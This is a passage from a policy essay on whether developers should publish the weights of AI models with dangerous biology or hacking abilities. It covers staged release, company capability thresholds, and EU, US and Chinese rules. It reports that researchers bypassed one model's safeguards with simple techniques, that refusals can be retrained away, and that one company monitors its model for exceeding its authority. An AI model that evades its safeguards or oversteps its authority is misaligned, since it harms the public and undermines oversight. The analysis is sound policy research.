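Improving the screening of DNA orders takes longer. One company could test its screening software against a new model and update the software within a buffer of several months. But getting every supplier to screen requires laws in many countries, followed by inspections, and legislators rarely finish such work in half a year.

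Vaccines take longer still. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited much longer for doses. Governments can stockpile vaccines against known threats such as smallpox, but not against a virus nobody has seen. Current lags are therefore roughly long enough to protect well-maintained software but too short for most biological defences.

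For biology, either defensive work has to begin before any model has the dangerous ability, or developers have to lengthen the buffer by withholding weights they could already publish. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score in private before any public model does. Defenders can use that extra time only if they hear about it, so closed developers could also help by warning health officials and DNA suppliers as soon as they see a dangerous ability in their unreleased models.

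### Staged release and GLM-5.3

A staged release widens access step by step, usually from vetted testers to a hosted service and then to public weights. OpenAI published increasingly large versions of GPT-2 over about nine months in 2019. The method suits an irreversible decision because the developer can stop or go back at every stage except the last.

Some problems come to light only when many people use a model, which is an objection to delaying the release of its weights. Offering the model as a hosted service first answers this objection, because it reveals many of those problems while the developer can still withdraw the model. Hosted use can't show what attackers could do by retraining the weights, so outside testers still have to try that separately.

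Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai wanted to strengthen its safeguards first because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, and calls this reason unusual.

Selected security partners were the first outsiders to use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, Z.ai then offered broader access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

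Z.ai published the model's scores for finding and exploiting flaws, which let outsiders see how capable it was. In the model card, Z.ai doesn't say what the security partners found, which safeguards it changed, or what result would have stopped the release, so it is hard to tell how much the staged period affected the decision. Z.ai had announced the length of the delay at the start and kept to it, which suggests it expected to release the model regardless of what the partners reported.

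Two weeks was also barely longer than an ordinary commercial gap between launching a model and publishing its weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model in July. Few software maintainers could confirm a large batch of new flaws, fix them and distribute the patches in that time.

Fasano and colleagues later bypassed the safeguards on Z.ai's model in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that did not work on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Stronger refusals would have delayed misuse only briefly, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public.

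By early September, Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads in the past month and 37 compressed versions of the original. These numbers give some idea of how quickly recall becomes impossible, though the number of downloads isn't the number of users.

The episode still did some good. Z.ai gave defenders access before attackers and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It also said publicly that a model's hacking ability was a reason to delay releasing its weights, which makes it harder for the next developer to claim that nobody delays weights on those grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models and have set no end date.

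Whether a short head start is enough depends on who has to use it. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Delangue's point fits software that one company can update for everyone, while Papadatos's fits organisations that have to make their own repairs.

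A staged release would be better if each step depended on meeting conditions rather than reaching a date. For a hacking model, the developer could give the makers of important software access first, then publish the weights once most users had installed fixes for the serious flaws the model found. For a model that might help with biological weapons, the developer would have to keep it hosted at least until a laboratory trial had finished and DNA suppliers had tested their screening against the model. That could easily take a year, and the developer would need to be willing to cancel the release during that time.

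## Where capability thresholds are set and who enforces them

If a release depends on meeting conditions, someone has to set those conditions and someone has to enforce them. So far, AI companies have written most of the conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed thresholds, but they wrote them mainly for models they host themselves.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for both biology and hacking. OpenAI summarizes a High model as one that could "amplify existing pathways" to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways" to it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

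Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The upper one concerns new weapons whose effects could be at least as bad as COVID-19.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give people with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat | Secures the weights and adds safeguards against misuse before release |
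| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Secures the weights and adds safeguards against misuse before release |
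| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Build working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a catastrophic weapon | Screens requests, limits exemptions to trusted users, looks for ways around its safeguards and secures the weights |
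| Anthropic, new weapons | Stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Applies protections at least as strong to more kinds of request, and advises governments on detecting such threats |

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold; the company covers hacking in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests to its Fable 5 model into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and responds differently to each. A developer of open-weight models can't do this because it never sees the requests.

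OpenAI and Anthropic both use fixed baselines for biology. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's upper level uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A competitor's release therefore can't bring a model back below the threshold. Anthropic can still cite competitors' models when deciding whether to go ahead, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision if that argument plays a major part.

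### Which safeguards survive publication

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much these thresholds rely on hosting. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had. In one test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

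OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and it later judged its added safeguards sufficient.

Most of those safeguards would disappear if OpenAI published the weights.

| Safeguard on Astra | What it does | With public weights |
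| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of tricks for getting hacking help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Stays in the model until someone trains it away |
| Classifiers | Separate programs look for signs of abuse | An attacker runs the model without them |
| Stricter treatment of risky accounts | The model refuses a wider range of requests | There are no accounts |
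| Limited access | A small group of testers gets the advanced hacking abilities first | Everyone gets them at once |
| Detection of past abuse | OpenAI searches for misuse and disrupts it | OpenAI has no records to search |
| Encryption of the weights | Thieves find the files harder to use | There is nothing left to steal |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company monitors all external use in which Astra operates software tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. The monitoring mainly checks whether the model exceeds its authority, so OpenAI would need it less if misuse were the only catastrophic risk, but would still need the other measures in the table.

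For a closed model, crossing the highest threshold led only to more safeguards and a delay of about four weeks. An open-weight developer applying the same rule would have to withhold the weights, because it can't provide most of the safeguards the rule requires. Meta's thresholds raise the same problem, since they allow the release of a high-risk model if safeguards reduce the risk.

For models that reach even the lower of Anthropic's biological thresholds, the company recommends that all developers make a strong case that neither ordinary use nor theft of the weights would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Publishing the weights gives everyone what a thief would get, so a developer could meet this standard with public weights only if the safeguards inside them withstood retraining, which nobody has shown for a frontier model.

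The alternative is to show that the model stays below the threshold even after retraining, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

A badly placed capability threshold does more harm when the model is open. If the threshold is too low, a closed developer adds unnecessary filters and annoys some honest users, while an open-weight developer withholds the weights from the public altogether. If it is too high, the closed developer can add safeguards later, but the open-weight developer can do very little.

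These rules also bind only the companies that wrote them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which broke into AISI's simulated small-company network in three of ten attempts, might well count as High under OpenAI's definition, but Moonshot was free to publish it.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework for developers in Moonshot's position. Tse and colleagues wrote it because nobody had set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. It accompanies a more general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, under which developers manage medium-risk models by checking users' identities, filtering requests and replies, and overseeing where people deploy the model. All three measures require the developer to control access to the model.

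Tse and colleagues assess a model on four dimensions.

1. Deployment environment means the setting in which people use the model and the rules that apply there. A closed developer can enforce the same limits on all its customers. People can run an open-weight model in a hospital, a bank or a private home, under different laws and often with no oversight.
2. Threat source means whoever or whatever might cause the harm. Tse and colleagues divide the relevant people into four groups: ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams who can retrain it fully, and well-resourced groups comparable to the original developer. An open release reaches all of them, and a professional team can pass an altered copy to ordinary users.
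3. Enabling capability means the abilities that make an attack possible, especially those whose absence would otherwise stop it. For an open-weight model, the developer should estimate the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them.
4. Societal resilience includes defences such as checks on DNA orders and better computer security. Open weights can also increase it, by letting defenders build their own tools.

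A model crosses the threshold when the danger from its environment, the attackers likely to use it and its abilities exceeds what society can absorb. A hacking model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable later if hospitals learn to patch their systems faster. OpenAI's definition of Critical does not account for such improvements in defense.

Resilience is harder to judge for pandemics. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of the "receiving society", but published weights reach every society, and a contagious virus can too. A country with good hospitals and strict DNA screening could still suffer from an outbreak that began somewhere without them. A developer assessing biological risk should therefore look at the weakest defences an attacker could exploit rather than the average.

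### Why open-weight thresholds should be lower

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. A closed developer can tolerate a more capable model because its access controls and monitoring prevent some of the harm. With public weights, more people can misuse the same ability and nobody can stop them. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous ability in larger models.

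How much lower the threshold should be depends on which version of the model the developer tests. Suppose a model is too dangerous to publish if it can score 50 out of 100 on some test. The developer's model scores 30 as released, because it refuses many of the questions, and 50 after an attacker removes the refusals. If the developer tests only the released version, it needs a threshold of 30 to catch the problem. If it removes the refusals before testing, it can leave the threshold at 50, because the score already includes what an attacker would gain. Lowering the threshold as well would count that gain twice.

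Even then, the developer needs a margin for error. Attackers may be better at retraining than the testers were, and training methods will improve after the release. A threshold of 50 on ExploitBench would easily have let GLM-5.2 through, but further training of the same base model soon took GLM-5.3 past it.

### Green, yellow and red

The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
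| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have altered for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows reports of their effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions | Widens access in stages, limits it to vetted researchers, or hosts the model while evaluating a release of the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a "red line" for a particular danger | Suspends or postpones the release |

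If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, Tse and colleagues can recommend only wider defensive measures.

The rules for open-weight and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A company can keep a closed model there indefinitely, behind filters and identity checks. Tse and colleagues don't specify what a developer must find before moving a yellow model from hosted access to public weights. They offer GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access, but Z.AI announced no such condition for that release.

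In practice, this is close to a policy for a world in which misuse is the only catastrophic risk. Tse and colleagues' list of risks includes misuse and accidents (such as a company weakening a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for ordinary work) but not loss of control. However, they take their red lines from the general framework, which has one for loss of control, so a model that crossed that line would still be in the red zone.

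### Who decides which zone a model is in

Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions to separate green from yellow and yellow from red. Their framework sets no numerical thresholds for the chance of an attack, the expected number of deaths or test scores, and they accept that developers with different attitudes to risk will reach different conclusions about the same model.

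Two developers could classify a new model with the hacking skill of Kimi K3.1 Pro differently. One could put it in the green zone because models like it have failed against a well-secured network and attackers already have Kimi. The other could put it in the yellow zone because it can break into a poorly protected small company for about $140. The framework provides no way to tell which developer is wrong, so the more optimistic one publishes the model.

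Capability thresholds are hard to quantify. In the earlier worked example, the break-even point for a release was an increase of about 0.03 percentage points in the yearly chance of a pandemic. A developer could set its threshold there, but no test can measure so small a change. Forecasts also vary widely. When Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

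A limit on test results would be more practical. For biology, a developer could promise to publish only if, in a laboratory trial, people using the retrained model did no better than people using the best existing open model, within a stated margin. The margin would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether the developer had kept its promise.

Tse and colleagues also want the amount of testing to depend on how an open model compares with closed ones. An open release that exceeds the closed frontier would need outside audits and the most intensive testing, while one well below it would need simpler checks. This saves small developers a lot of work. But when a much better closed model appears, an open model can fall well below the frontier without becoming any less dangerous. GPT-6 Astra's success on the Zero Energy network left Kimi K3.1 Pro far behind in that test, yet Kimi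 could still attack the same small companies. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether a series of releases has changed where the threshold should be.

### Rules that companies can rewrite

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report if the report covers a sufficiently advanced model and the public version leaves out important information, but the reviewer can't block a release.

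The companies can also change their thresholds. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra approached the Critical level. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July, one of which redefined its threshold for new weapons.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic instead separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It reasons that if careful companies paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This resembles the argument for releasing open weights because others will do so anyway, but it concerns closed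 models.

Some of these changes may be improvements, since early thresholds were partly guesses. But a threshold does little to restrain a company that can move it when a model gets close to it. Zhang notes that it is unclear whether companies would keep such commitments under pressure.

California's SB 53 makes developers' safety promises somewhat more binding. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. If the framework forbids publishing a model above some capability threshold, the law gives the developer a reason to comply before the weights are public. But the developer chooses the threshold, so it can set a lenient one.

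### What European law requires before release

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and for companies that build on their models. Constantin explains that open-source models are exempt if the weights and information about the architecture and use are public, and if the licence allows commercial use and sets no limit on the number of users. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open limits the commercial terms, so the model might not qualify. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

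The exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that reflects the scale of training and does not directly measure ability in biology or hacking. Developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attackers, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, whatever the licence.

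The main strength of European law is that it can apply before weights are public. It requires developers to assess and reduce the risk, but it does not specify a biological or cyber ability that rules out publication. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though after publication such an order could only slow the spread of copies.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release, and instead emphasises safeguards before release and warnings to users. Meta declined to sign the code but is still bound by the Act.

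Someone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties if the changes significantly affect its abilities or systemic risk. This could restrain a company that openly sells a retrained model, but it will not stop an anonymous person from posting a version with the refusals removed.

### American policy

The United States has no comparable federal law. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had imposed safety standards and reporting requirements on developers of advanced AI models. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models and left the decision to release them to the developer. It also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, but gave officials no power to stop a release.

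A June 2026 executive order moved the government closer to controlling releases. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but describes the resulting system as licensing in practice.

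Early access would suit open-weight models well, because officials could find a problem before release, while the developer could still respond. Thirty days is enough for many automated hacking tests but far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. However, participation is voluntary, and MacCarthy found that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models, the only ones that cannot be corrected after release.

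Congress has focused more on Chinese models that are already public. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a 20 November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, which recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American alternatives. Such a ban could keep a power company from relying on software that the company's owners distrust. It would not prevent misuse, because it restricts only contractors and infrastructure operators after a model is published, and criminals could still download the model.

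### What export controls can reach

Export controls are the strongest tool the US government has used against a model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an order of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. It later restored them.

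The order worked because the models were on computers that Anthropic controlled. If the company had published the weights, the order would have left every existing copy running. Khawam argues that export controls can still help with open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

The clearest point for enforcement is just before an American developer publishes a model's weights. Posting them online makes them available to foreigners everywhere, so a licence requirement could in effect forbid the release. The Johns Hopkins Center had this kind of narrow control in mind in 2024. But American export rules generally don't cover already-published software and technology. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 followed the same principle, controlling the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempting published ones. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

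Controls on advanced chips make it harder for a foreign company to train the next model. They do much less to limit the use of existing models, since someone can run Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers. They also apply equally to a Chinese laboratory that would publish a dangerous model and one that would keep it closed.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could also refuse to list a dangerous model before most people had a copy, though the developer could post the files elsewhere. Tse and colleagues regard these sites as where oversight of open-weight models actually happens. But they note that the original model's use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads an altered version, so a site would need to check altered versions too.

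### China's planned rules

Chinese rules could matter more than American ones, because so many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to open and closed models. According to the Centre for Future Generations, they focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to the problems of advanced AI.

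Tse and colleagues report that a national standards committee, TC260, has advised open-model developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses. These measures could reduce careless use, but a list of prohibited uses has no effect on someone planning an attack.

China may adopt stronger rules. The Chinese news site ifeng reported on 3 November 2026 that the country's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Those standards could require worst-case testing before a developer publishes weights and specify which results forbid publication, but it isn't clear from the announcement whether they will do either. If they did, they would bind Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI before release, when American controls on published weights would be of no use.
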